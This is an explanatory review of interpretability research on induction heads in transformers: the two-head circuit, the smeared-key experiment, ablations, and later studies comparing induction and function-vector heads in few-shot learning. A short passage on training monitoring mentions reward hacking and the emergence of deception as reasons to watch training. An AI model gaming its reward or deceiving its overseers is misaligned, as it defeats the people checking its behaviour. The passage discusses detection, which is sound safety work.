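# Induction heads and grokking circuits: what two interpretability results explained and what came of them

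## How a finding inside a network can add to what its outputs show

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a trained neural network performs by studying its weights and internal activity. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs fit the training data. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes the resulting computation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it.

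Arguments over whether interpretability research yields real science often focus on two results. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues described induction heads, a kind of component in language models, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock) in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). People cite these results because each links an abrupt event in training to identifiable parts of a network. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) calls the two events the "most celebrated breakthroughs" of this kind.

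### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training raises the probability of the token that did come next. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is 0.69 nats when p is 0.5 and 0.11 nats when p is 0.9. The loss curve plots the average loss across tokens as training proceeds.

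Most language models today are transformers. A transformer holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token in the text and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A standard layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The MLP works on each token's vector separately, while an attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The head computes a "query" from the current token's vector, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector of every token so far. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight that token gets, and the weights add up to one. The head then adds the weighted average of the values to the current token's vector. A head that gives most of its weight to one token "attends" to that token.

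Heads and MLPs add to the vector and never overwrite it. If $h_0$ is a token's vector at the start, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $k$ contribute, then after $L$ layers (leaving aside some rescaling) the vector is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

This sum is a large part of why transformers suit this kind of analysis. Researchers can ask what each part contributed, and a head in a later layer can use what a head in an earlier layer added.

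A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. Researchers test whether a behaviour depends on a part by ablation, which means removing the part, or replacing its output with an average, and running the model again. If performance falls, the behaviour depends on that part. They can also disable everything outside the supposed circuit to see whether the circuit is enough on its own. Few circuits pass both tests cleanly. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance, and they note that networks often have redundant routes to the same output.

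Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, matters a good deal for the modular-addition network. If two settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, weight decay favours the one with smaller weights.

### Abrupt changes during training

A phase change is an abrupt change in what a model can do during training. Olsson and colleagues compare it to ice melting because both alter large-scale behaviour and small-scale structure. The comparison is imperfect, because the ability may appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops slowly.

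In grokking, a network answers its training examples perfectly for a long time while doing badly on unseen cases. Then, with no change to the data or the training procedure, its performance on the unseen cases climbs steeply. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. Almost all known examples come from closed problems of this sort, and the setup differs from large language model training in dataset size, strength of weight decay and number of passes over the data.

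Safety researchers care about abrupt changes because an ability can appear between one saved copy of a model and the next, so a clean test result on the earlier copy may give little assurance about the later one. Both the induction-head and the modular-addition papers give the example of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score highly without doing what its designers wanted. Nanda and colleagues point to earlier work in which increasing the number of weights by only 30% was enough to bring it on. That jump came with model size, not training time, and evidence for one kind of jump is not automatically evidence for the other, though the literature often treats them together. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that developers should monitor training for the circuits behind dangerous abilities such as deception or autonomous hacking,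 and not wait to audit the finished model.

Monitoring of that kind needs a signal that comes before the behaviour. Such a signal is called a progress measure, a quantity that moves steadily before an abrupt change in performance and is causally linked to it. Without the causal link, the number of training steps would count as a progress measure, since it also rises steadily before every jump but doesn't explain it.

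### Three ways to watch a model train

Training computes the loss anyway, so the loss curve requires no extra computation. It reliably shows whether the model is improving overall, and a change that affects a large share of all text will appear as a bump. Narrower changes mostly disappear in the average, so a smooth curve is poor evidence that nothing abrupt happened. If a skill matters for one token in a thousand and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops by 2 nats, the average drops by 0.002 nats. Olsson and colleagues say that even the emergence of arithmetic would be microscopic on the curve. Many such drops at different times also add up to a smooth curve, which is the main argument of Kangaslahti and colleagues. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) makes a similar point about models trained to fill in missing words, citing a conjecture that "phase transitions are everywhere".

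Splitting up the loss can reveal more about what a network learns. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) follows individual tokens in context and finds patterns of learning that the curve for the whole corpus does not capture. Kangaslahti and colleagues also divide the change in each example's loss according to the directions in which the weights moved, then group examples whose losses fell together. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping by ordinary loss recovered the positions of the digits, while grouping by the divided loss also recovered the skill of carrying. This method already draws partly on the network's internals, because it uses the movement of the weights. It shows which examples improved together and when, but researchers still have to work out what the network now computes.

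A behavioural probe is a test that looks only at a model's inputs and outputs, such as a set of sums or a benchmark of exam questions. Researchers can run it on each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Behavioural probes are quick, take little compute, and measure what people usually care about, which is whether the model can do the task. But they can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. For example, a test might require a ten-digit answer and give no credit for a partly correct one. If the model gets each digit right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it passes about 11% of the time; at 0.9 it passes 35% of the time, and at 0.99 about 90%. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports a similar pattern. On tasks where performance seemed to jump between finished models of increasing size, it grew fairly smoothly over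 the course of training, though with a lot of fluctuation. However, Barez and colleagues list several jumps that remain under continuous scoring, some of them in the loss on single examples.

Different computations can produce the same outputs, so outputs alone may not show how a model reached them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a study in which GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether a reader can track a character's false belief. When another researcher made small changes to the stories that left the required inference intact, performance dropped sharply. The original score was accurate, but it didn't establish how the model had reached its answers, and it may have relied on patterns memorized from the training data. Better behavioural tests, such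 as the altered stories, can rule out some explanations but may still leave more than one. Behavioural tests also can't establish that a model lacks an ability, because a different prompt might have brought it out.

An internal measurement is a number that researchers compute from a checkpoint's weights or activity, such as how strongly a head attends to a certain kind of token or how much the loss changes when they ablate a chosen part. It can reveal a structure that is still forming, even if the test scores have not changed. In the models studied in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, for example, attention heads came to follow grammatical relations during a sharp fall in the loss, and accuracy on a grammar benchmark rose only afterwards. Suppressing the attention pattern delayed the grammatical ability.

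Internal measurements also have serious drawbacks. Researchers usually have to know what to look for, which tends to require analyzing the trained network first. This is slow work, and Nanda and colleagues say that theirs took a great deal of manual effort for one small network and one task. An explanation that holds at one checkpoint may fail at another, because a part can change its function during training. Looking for a single part responsible for a jump can also mislead. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which gradual changes in many heads added up to a sharp transition, although no individual head changed abruptly.

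The word "probe" has a second meaning in this literature. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. Unlike a behavioural probe, it needs access to the inside of the model. A successful linear probe shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

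### Four questions to ask of an internal finding

We should judge a finding inside a network against the best available measurements of its outputs, not just the average loss curve. If the losses on individual tokens already show that something changed, and when, we should credit the internal analysis only with what it adds to that. It might explain why the change happened, provide an earlier signal, or identify a part that engineers can alter.

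A part of a network and an ability can appear at the same time without one causing the other, because a great deal changes early in training and some third change may have produced both. Millière and Buckner use a standard from the philosophy of science, under which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Ablation, which here means removing a part from a finished model, is an intervention of this kind, but it shows only that the finished model depends on the part, not that the ability arose because the part formed. To establish that, researchers have to interfere with training, by preventing the part from forming or by making it form earlier, and check whether the development of the ability changes too.

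A finding inside a network can add to what its outputs show if it predicts something before the training run. Hindsight can make a finding look predictive when it wasn't, because thousands of quantities change during training, and anyone who already knows when a jump occurred can search for one that rose beforehand. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes lead to changes in behaviour is retrospective. Researchers study the completed mechanism, derive a measure from it and then apply that measure to earlier saved checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, saying that they have no general way to predict when a phase change will come. Forecasting the exact moment is a demanding standard, though, and it would also count if someone used the mechanism to predict correctly, before training, what a different dataset or strength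 of weight decay would do.

Finally, it matters whether anyone acted on the finding, since a correct explanation can leave practice unchanged. Barez and colleagues caution that finding a mechanism, even with good causal evidence, does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour, and that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another. Evidence that someone acted on a finding would be a design, training or monitoring decision that would have gone differently without it. Citations are much weaker evidence, since a designer may cite a finding as motivation for a choice that trial and error had already settled.

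## The 2022 finding that induction heads form when in-context learning jumps

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with one or two layers and no MLPs. They identified and named induction heads in a two-layer model, and their paper credits the discovery to Chris Olah, one of its authors. Less than three months later, Olsson and colleagues, mostly the same group at the AI company Anthropic, published a study of 34 models during training. They found that induction heads form in the same short stretch of training in which models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

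### The two-head circuit

Suppose a text mentions "Mr Dursley" and a few sentences later the model reaches another "Mr". An induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. In general, it finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever token followed it. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens they are, so it also works for pairs that never occurred together in the training data. (Real tokenizers split "Dursley" into several pieces, but it is simpler to treat it as one token here.)

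A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each token to the one just before it. At "Dursley", it attends to "Mr" and adds information about "Mr" to the vector for "Dursley". That vector now encodes both the current token and the previous one, in different directions.

The induction head sits in a later layer. When the model reaches the second "Mr", the head computes a query that encodes "Mr" and compares it with the key of every earlier token. Its weights build each key from the part of the vector where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "Dursley" also encodes "Mr". This key matches the query, so the head gives most of its attention to "Dursley". The value comes from the part of the same vector that records the token itself, so the head copies "Dursley" to the current position, which makes "Dursley" more probable as the next token. If the current token has not appeared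 before, the head attends to a marker at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

The circuit needs two layers because of how a head computes its attention. Before rescaling, the score that the token at position $i$ gives to the token at position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two tokens' vectors and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's weights for queries and keys. In the first layer, $x_j$ contains nothing about the token at $j-1$. A first-layer head therefore has to give "Dursley" the same score whether "Mr" or "Aunt" came before it. By the second layer, $x_j$ includes what the previous-token head added, and the score can depend on it.

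One-layer models can do some copying. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer without MLPs amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus a large set of "skip-trigrams", patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together change the probability of a particular next token. In the model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied. Such a head might copy "Dursley" after "Mr" because surnames often follow "Mr" in the training data, but it can't distinguish the surname that followed "Mr" last time from any other surname in the text, so it would copy those too. The same limitation means that a single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote the errors "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

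### How well the explanation fits the heads

Elhage and colleagues tested their account by giving the two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which words go together are useless on such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated.

The researchers also checked the weights directly. If the account is right, the matrix that compares queries with keys should favour matches between identical tokens, and the matrix that carries the value to the output should make a token raise its own probability. Both properties tend to give these matrices positive eigenvalues (roughly, directions that the matrix maps back onto themselves with the same sign). All the induction heads scored near the extreme on both counts. The researchers had picked out these heads partly because they drew strongly on a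 first-layer head, so they asked whether the check was circular. It could still have failed, because a strong connection could just as well have had the wrong sign.

A later correction fixed one diagram that a bug in the team's software had affected. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, not only the previous one.

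Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported how well the theory describes these heads in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. His group trained its own two-layer models and replaced each head's attention with the idealized version from the theory. It then measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating the head was recovered by this replacement. For the previous-token head, the replacement recovered 99%. For the induction head, attention to exact matches of one token recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The simple description therefore left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even in these small models.

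A different circuit can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads use token positions. An earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and the induction head then attends one position later. So for larger models they needed a definition that didn't assume a particular arrangement of weights.

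### A definition that works in larger models

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that induction would predict next and raises that token's probability. To test for the first property, they repeat a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and calculate the prefix-matching score, the average share of attention that the head gives to the right token. A copying score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how much the head's output raises the tokens it attends to relative to other tokens. Some heads in the largest models match prefixes well but have a negative copying score, so they attend to the predicted token but make it less likely.

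Most of the 34 models were small transformers with one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without. Six had a more ordinary design and ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The rest were used in an experiment on architecture.

People often use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model gets a task right after a handful of worked examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues use a broader measure, the token-loss difference, which is how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This captures every way a longer context helps prediction, including remembering a character's name, so it doesn't isolate any particular skill. Whether induction heads also account for few-shot accuracy is a separate question, which later researchers have studied by comparing them with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which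 task the examples demonstrate.

### What changed in the models' outputs

The token-loss difference stayed below 0.15 nats early in training, then rose abruptly to roughly 0.4 nats and stayed there. Olsson and colleagues place the rise between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training data, or between 1 and 3 billion for the small models. In the largest models, the rise comes perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. At 0.15 nats the ratio is about 1.16.

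The positions 50 and 500 are somewhat arbitrary, but the jump doesn't depend on them. Before the change, the loss mostly stopped falling after the 50th token of a text, so more context barely improved predictions. After the change, the loss kept falling beyond that token.

One-layer models never made the jump. In every model with more than one layer, the loss curve has a small bump at the jump, where the loss briefly falls more steeply than just before or after. Olsson and colleagues report that this is the only place on the curve where improvement does not keep slowing. In the small models, it is also where the loss first diverges from that of the one-layer model. A visible bump suggests that predictions changed on a large share of text.

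To find out which predictions changed, the team recorded the loss on 10,000 individual tokens, each from a different text, at every checkpoint. They then reduced these losses to the two directions in which they varied most and plotted each model's path through training. The path turns sharply during the jump, except in one-layer models. The turn means that the models began to improve on a different set of tokens than before.

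In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, for example, the models became much better during the jump at predicting the last piece of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times in the passage. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times. Olsson and colleagues offer this passage only as an illustration. Still, the new mistake is more informative than the improvement, because many kinds of learning would make a model better at repeated phrases, while this mistake is what we would expect from a rule that copies whatever came next last time.

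The size of the jump barely varies between models. A two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model both end up near 0.4 nats, although the large model has lower loss at every position. It gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, and after that both models lower their loss by about the same amount. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls this strange and doesn't fully explain it. The token-loss difference is a poor measure of how much more large models can do with a prompt, since it is about the same for tiny models.

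### Heads that form in the same window

In the small models with more than one layer, Olsson and colleagues found that the prefix-matching scores of a few heads went from low to high while the token-loss difference was rising. They saw the same timing in the larger models and in small models trained on a different dataset made up only of books. No head in the one-layer models developed a high score, which is expected because the circuit needs at least two layers.

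This is only a correlation by itself, though a striking one because two abrupt changes coincide across many models. The 34 models are not fully independent, because models trained on the same dataset saw the same texts in the same order, and the team trained each model only once.

Olsson and colleagues also ruled out a change in the training schedule as the cause of both events. They lowered the weight decay of the small models at about 5 billion tokens, too late to have caused either event. The learning rate (the size of each training step) rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the window in the small models. But in-context learning didn't jump in the one-layer models, which followed the same schedule, so the schedule alone can't explain the jump.

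### The smeared-key experiment

The mechanism suggests a stronger test. An ordinary transformer needs a second layer for induction only because the key at "Dursley" must contain information about "Mr". If the architecture supplied that information directly, one layer should be enough.

Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the way heads compute their keys. In their "smeared key" models, each head $h$ replaces the key at position $j$ with a mixture of that key and the key of the token before:

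$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $\alpha^h$ is a single number the head learns during training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is close to 1, the head works as usual. If it is close to 0, the key at "Dursley" is almost entirely the key of "Mr", so a query from the second "Mr" will match it without a previous-token head. The formula does not change the values, so the head still copies "Dursley".

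If induction heads are the main cause of the jump, one-layer models with smeared keys should show it too. Deeper models with smeared keys might show it sooner, because they no longer have to develop a previous-token head first. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. These predictions would have been hard to derive from a loss curve or test scores, which show that one-layer models miss the jump but not which small change would let them make it.

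The results favoured induction heads as the main cause. The one-layer model with smeared keys made the jump, while an ordinary one-layer model trained in exactly the same way did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys made it earlier than its ordinary counterpart. (The paper's text says that the jump also comes earlier in larger models, but its results cover only one and two layers.)

Unlike an ablation, this experiment changed the course of training, so it bears on whether induction heads cause in-context learning. However, the effect may not be due to induction heads alone, because every head in the model gets the new kind of key, and keys that reflect two neighbouring tokens might also help with other things, such as recognizing two-word phrases. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in the token-loss difference, and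 they say that larger models may well rely on other mechanisms too.

### Removing heads from small models

Olsson and colleagues also removed attention heads one at a time from the small models at checkpoints throughout training, and measured the loss on 10,000 texts after each removal. These ablations, more than 50,000 in total, accounted for most of the computing effort.

Each ablation took two runs. The first recorded where every head attended. In the second, the team set one head's output to zero and forced all the other heads to attend exactly as they had before. This isolates what a head contributes through its own output. Because the method holds attention fixed, it can't show the importance of the previous-token head, which contributes to the circuit by changing where the induction head attends.

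In the small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference came from the induction heads, from the start of the jump to the end of training. The team also compared how each ablation changed the losses on individual tokens with how those losses had changed during the jump. Removing an induction head pushed the losses back toward their values before the jump. This is better evidence than the fall in the token-loss difference alone, because it shows that the heads matter for the same predictions that changed.

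Oddly, removing most of the other heads made the token-loss difference larger. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge of the language or the context, so a model whose general knowledge is damaged gains more from the context. The measure can therefore rise because a model has become worse at everything else, even if it hasn't become better at using context.

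The ablations are harder to interpret in small models with MLPs. Without MLPs, a model's output is close to the sum of its heads' contributions, so removing one head is a fair way to measure what it contributes. An MLP can combine the outputs of several heads, and removing one head might disrupt the MLP for reasons unrelated to that head's usual function. If two heads do the same job, removing just one may have little effect. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" treats the ablations as conclusive for small models without MLPs, but only suggestive for those with them.

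Olsson and colleagues list a few results that didn't fit, without explaining them. In the six-layer model without MLPs, a head that is not an induction head developed late in training, and removing it also had an effect similar to reversing the jump. In the six-layer model with MLPs, one induction head had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from all the others.

### Induction heads that translate and match patterns

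The definition of an induction head covers only literal copying of random tokens, which seems far from what large models do with a prompt. To make the link to in-context learning more plausible, Olsson and colleagues searched their 13-billion-parameter model for induction heads that also did something more abstract, and described three.

One head does little more than repeat text. When the Harry Potter passage is followed by a second copy of its opening sentences, the head attends to the matching place in the first copy and raises the probability of the word that came next there.

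Another head helps with translation. The team gave the model the same sentence in English, French and German. In the later versions, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that came next in meaning, and its attention moved back and forth where the word order differed. The head has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of 0.20, and it doesn't always raise the probability of the correct translation directly. The team guesses that later layers process its output further.

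The last head picks out categories. The team wrote lines such as "July lion: 0" and "gray pineapple: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head should attend to earlier lines of the same category. It gave about 65% of its attention to correct positions on a range of similar problems, where a head that ignored the categories would manage about a quarter. It often passed over lines that shared a word but had the wrong pattern. After "January bird", for instance, it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird". (The paper places this head in layer 8 of 40 in one passage and in layer 26 in another.)

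All three heads also pass the strict test on random tokens, so they meet the definition of induction heads. One possible explanation is that the head matches whatever earlier layers have written into the vectors. If those layers give an English word and its French equivalent similar vectors, then a head that matches similar vectors will find translations as readily as exact repeats. Olsson and colleagues couldn't confirm this, because they had no way to reverse-engineer heads in a large model with MLPs. They also chose the three heads as interesting examples, and didn't measure how the model's translations or category labels change without them. The examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than copy, but they don't show how much of the model's use of context comes from induction heads.

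### Which findings needed a look inside

The jump in in-context learning could have been seen without looking inside the model. The following table groups the findings by how they were measured.

| Finding | How the team obtained it | Models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bump in the loss | Loss curve | All with more than one layer |
| Token-loss difference rises to about 0.4 nats | Outputs: loss at different positions in a text | All with more than one layer |
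| Repeated phrases become easier, broken repetitions harder | Outputs: loss on individual tokens | An illustrative passage |
| One-layer models don't jump | Outputs: comparison of models with different depths | Small models |
| Heads with high prefix-matching scores form in the same window | Inside: where heads attend | All with more than one layer |
| Smeared keys give one-layer models the jump | Prediction from the circuit, checked on outputs | One and two layers |
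| Removing induction heads removes most of the token-loss difference | Inside: ablation | Small models without MLPs |
| Some induction heads translate or match categories | Inside: where heads attend and what they promote | Three heads in one 13-billion-parameter model |

Measuring the model's outputs shows when the change happens, how large it is and roughly which predictions it affects. A researcher who noticed the "Mrs Potter" mistake could have guessed that the model was following a copying rule, then tested that guess without access to the weights by checking whether the model predicts the second half of a repeated random sequence.

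Studying the circuit provided an explanation of why depth matters and a way to change the outcome. Outputs alone would show that one-layer models behave differently, but not which of their many differences from deeper models is responsible. The circuit analysis identified one specific mechanism that one-layer models lack, and the smeared-key experiment supplied only that. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found that one-layer transformers don't follow the same scaling laws (the regular relationships between a model's size and its loss) as deeper ones, and Olsson and colleagues think the absence of induction heads is a plausible reason.

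The prefix-matching scores rise in the same window as the token-loss difference, so they did not provide an early warning of the jump. The paper also doesn't use them to forecast when the jump will happen in a new model.

### Why the case is weaker for large models

Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLPs. They rate it as medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most of the token-loss difference in large models.

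Part of the problem is that the larger models have few checkpoints. The small models have 200 each, about 40 of them between 1 and 3 billion tokens, so their curves are detailed in that range. The six larger models have only 14 or 15 each, because the team saved them at doubling intervals. One is at 2.15 billion tokens. In the four smaller of the six models, the next two are at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. Two changes that seem simultaneous in these models may therefore have happened at different times between the same two neighbouring checkpoints.

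There are also no ablations for the larger models. A larger model has more heads to remove, and testing each removal takes more compute, so the total compute grows faster than model size. The smeared-key experiment stopped at two layers as well. Both kinds of evidence that come closest to showing cause and effect are therefore missing for the models people actually use.

A steady token-loss difference after the jump doesn't show that the same heads remain responsible for it. A model's predictions at the 50th token keep improving during training. To keep its predictions at the 500th token 0.4 nats better, the model has to extract harder-to-get information from the context, and it may develop other mechanisms to do so. Olsson and colleagues therefore think the case for induction heads is stronger at the time of the jump than at the end of training.

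"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" treats a shared cause as the most serious alternative explanation. An induction head depends on one layer using what another layer wrote, and the jump may be the moment when a model learns to combine layers in general. Induction heads would then form at that point, but so would other mechanisms that combine heads, and those would account for some of the improvement.

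The smeared-key experiment is evidence that other combinations of heads don't cause the jump in small models. A one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first, but it still made the jump once its keys carried information about the previous token. A larger model, however, has many more heads and so room for many more combinations. If these all form together, those unrelated to induction could account for more of the improvement than the induction heads do, and the large models' loss curves, token-loss differences and prefix-matching scores would look the same.

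## Whether induction heads drive few-shot learning in larger models

Olsson and colleagues never removed an attention head from a large model, so their study left open how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning at that scale. Researchers have still often read it as showing that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, including few-shot learning, in models of every size. If that reading is right, removing a large model's induction heads should make it much worse at learning from examples in a prompt.

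### Removing induction heads from larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Crosbie and Shutova tested whether induction heads drive few-shot learning in two open models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304). They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with their averages over ordinary text. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

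One of their tasks uses sequences of four letters. The label is "Foo" if a pair of letters repeats, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters are random. The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to learn the rule from examples. Without any, it is right about half the time. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Removing about ten induction heads, 1% of the model's heads, cut this to 59.7%, while removing random heads cut it only to 85.9%. InternLM2-20B lost less, falling from 88.1% to 73.4%.

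The often-repeated figure of "up to 32%" comes from Llama-3-8B, whose accuracy fell by 31.6 percentage points, the largest drop from any of the 1% ablations. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) cites the figure as a reduction in few-shot gains, but the ablation removed roughly three quarters of those gains, since the examples had raised accuracy about 41 points above guessing.

The effect also appeared on ordinary language tasks. For instance, when Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, removing the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores eliminated 63.8% of the benefit of having examples, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a hate-speech task, however, removing the high-scoring heads did not do considerably more harm than removing random ones.

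Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Accuracy on the repeated-letter task fell to 65.3%, almost as far as when they removed the heads. This is good evidence that the heads help because of where they attend. It doesn't show that the heads then copy the information they find there, and Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute.

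### Heads that encode the task

Suppose a prompt reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The model can't produce the right answer, "Cairo", by copying a token, because it isn't in the prompt. It has to infer from the examples that the task is to name capitals, and then name Egypt's.

Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) found that models represent such a task as a vector, now usually called a function vector. Researchers can extract it from the outputs of certain attention heads, called function-vector heads, while the model reads a prompt with examples. If they add the vector to the model's activity on a prompt without useful examples, the model often still performs the task.

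Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Four were versions of GPT-2, one was Llama 2, and seven were from Pythia, a family of models with public training checkpoints.

Their induction score is essentially the prefix-matching score, averaged over 1,000 sequences in which the same 50 random tokens appear twice.

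The function-vector score comes from an intervention. For a task $t$, such as naming antonyms, Yin and Steinhardt first record the head's average output $\bar{a}_t$ over prompts with ten correct examples. They then shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "short" and the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. Finally, they run the model on this shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ with the head's output replaced by $\bar{a}_t$, and see how much more probability the model gives to the correct answer $y$:

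$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}_t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of $y$, and $a$ is the head's output. A high score means the head's output alone restores some of what the shuffling destroyed. The researchers average the score over many tasks, with 100 prompts for each.

The two scores mostly pick out different heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. (In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so a 5% overlap is one head.) Function-vector heads also tend to be in slightly later layers. But the scores are correlated. In most of the models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

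### Sparing one kind of head while removing the other

Yin and Steinhardt first removed the 1% to 20% of heads that ranked highest on each score, including any that ranked highly on both. They tested the models on 19 tasks that they hadn't used to find the function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt performance more than removing induction heads, but removing induction heads still hurt it more than removing random heads, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. As they removed more heads, the two kinds looked about equally important.

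However, the larger ablations of induction heads and function vector heads also had more heads in common. For example, ablating the top 100 induction heads would remove a head that ranks fiftieth for induction but third for function vectors. The researcher may then attribute the damage to the loss of induction when it came from the loss of a function vector head.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment "with exclusion". They removed the $n$ heads with the highest induction scores, skipping any in the top 2% by function-vector score. When removing function-vector heads, they likewise skipped any in the top 2% by induction score.

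In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced it substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between their effects widened with model size. This is strong evidence that induction heads do not account for most few-shot learning in larger models.

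The control protects only the top 2% of heads on each measure, so each ablation still removes some that score fairly high on the other. But this is true of both ablations, and only one did much harm. A more serious limitation is that neither ablation removes the heads that score very high on both measures, so the experiment can't show which of their two functions matters.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations with exclusion on three new models of about 3 billion parameters. One was an ordinary transformer, one grew from four layers to 36 during training as the researchers repeatedly duplicated blocks of layers, and one passed its activity through one block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. But in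 the larger ablations, removing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends on how it was built as well as on its size.

Crosbie and Shutova may have found so much more damage for two reasons. The first, proposed by Yin and Steinhardt, is that some of the heads Crosbie and Shutova removed were also acting as function-vector heads. Blocking attention doesn't rule this out, because a head that can't attend to the labels can't use them to identify the task either. The second is that the tasks differ. "Foo" and "Bar" are both in the prompt, so a head that finds a similar example and copies its label will get the answer right. Many tasks in the collection that Yin and Steinhardt drew on, such as naming capitals, need an answer that may appear nowhere in the examples. Repeating the letter tasks with function-vector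 heads spared would help distinguish these explanations, but neither paper reports that experiment.

### Why the two measures disagree

When Yin and Steinhardt measured the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy, the result reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although this gap narrowed as the models grew. Kapl and colleagues found the same reversal in all three of their models. Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from the 2022 paper's mainly because of the choice of measure.

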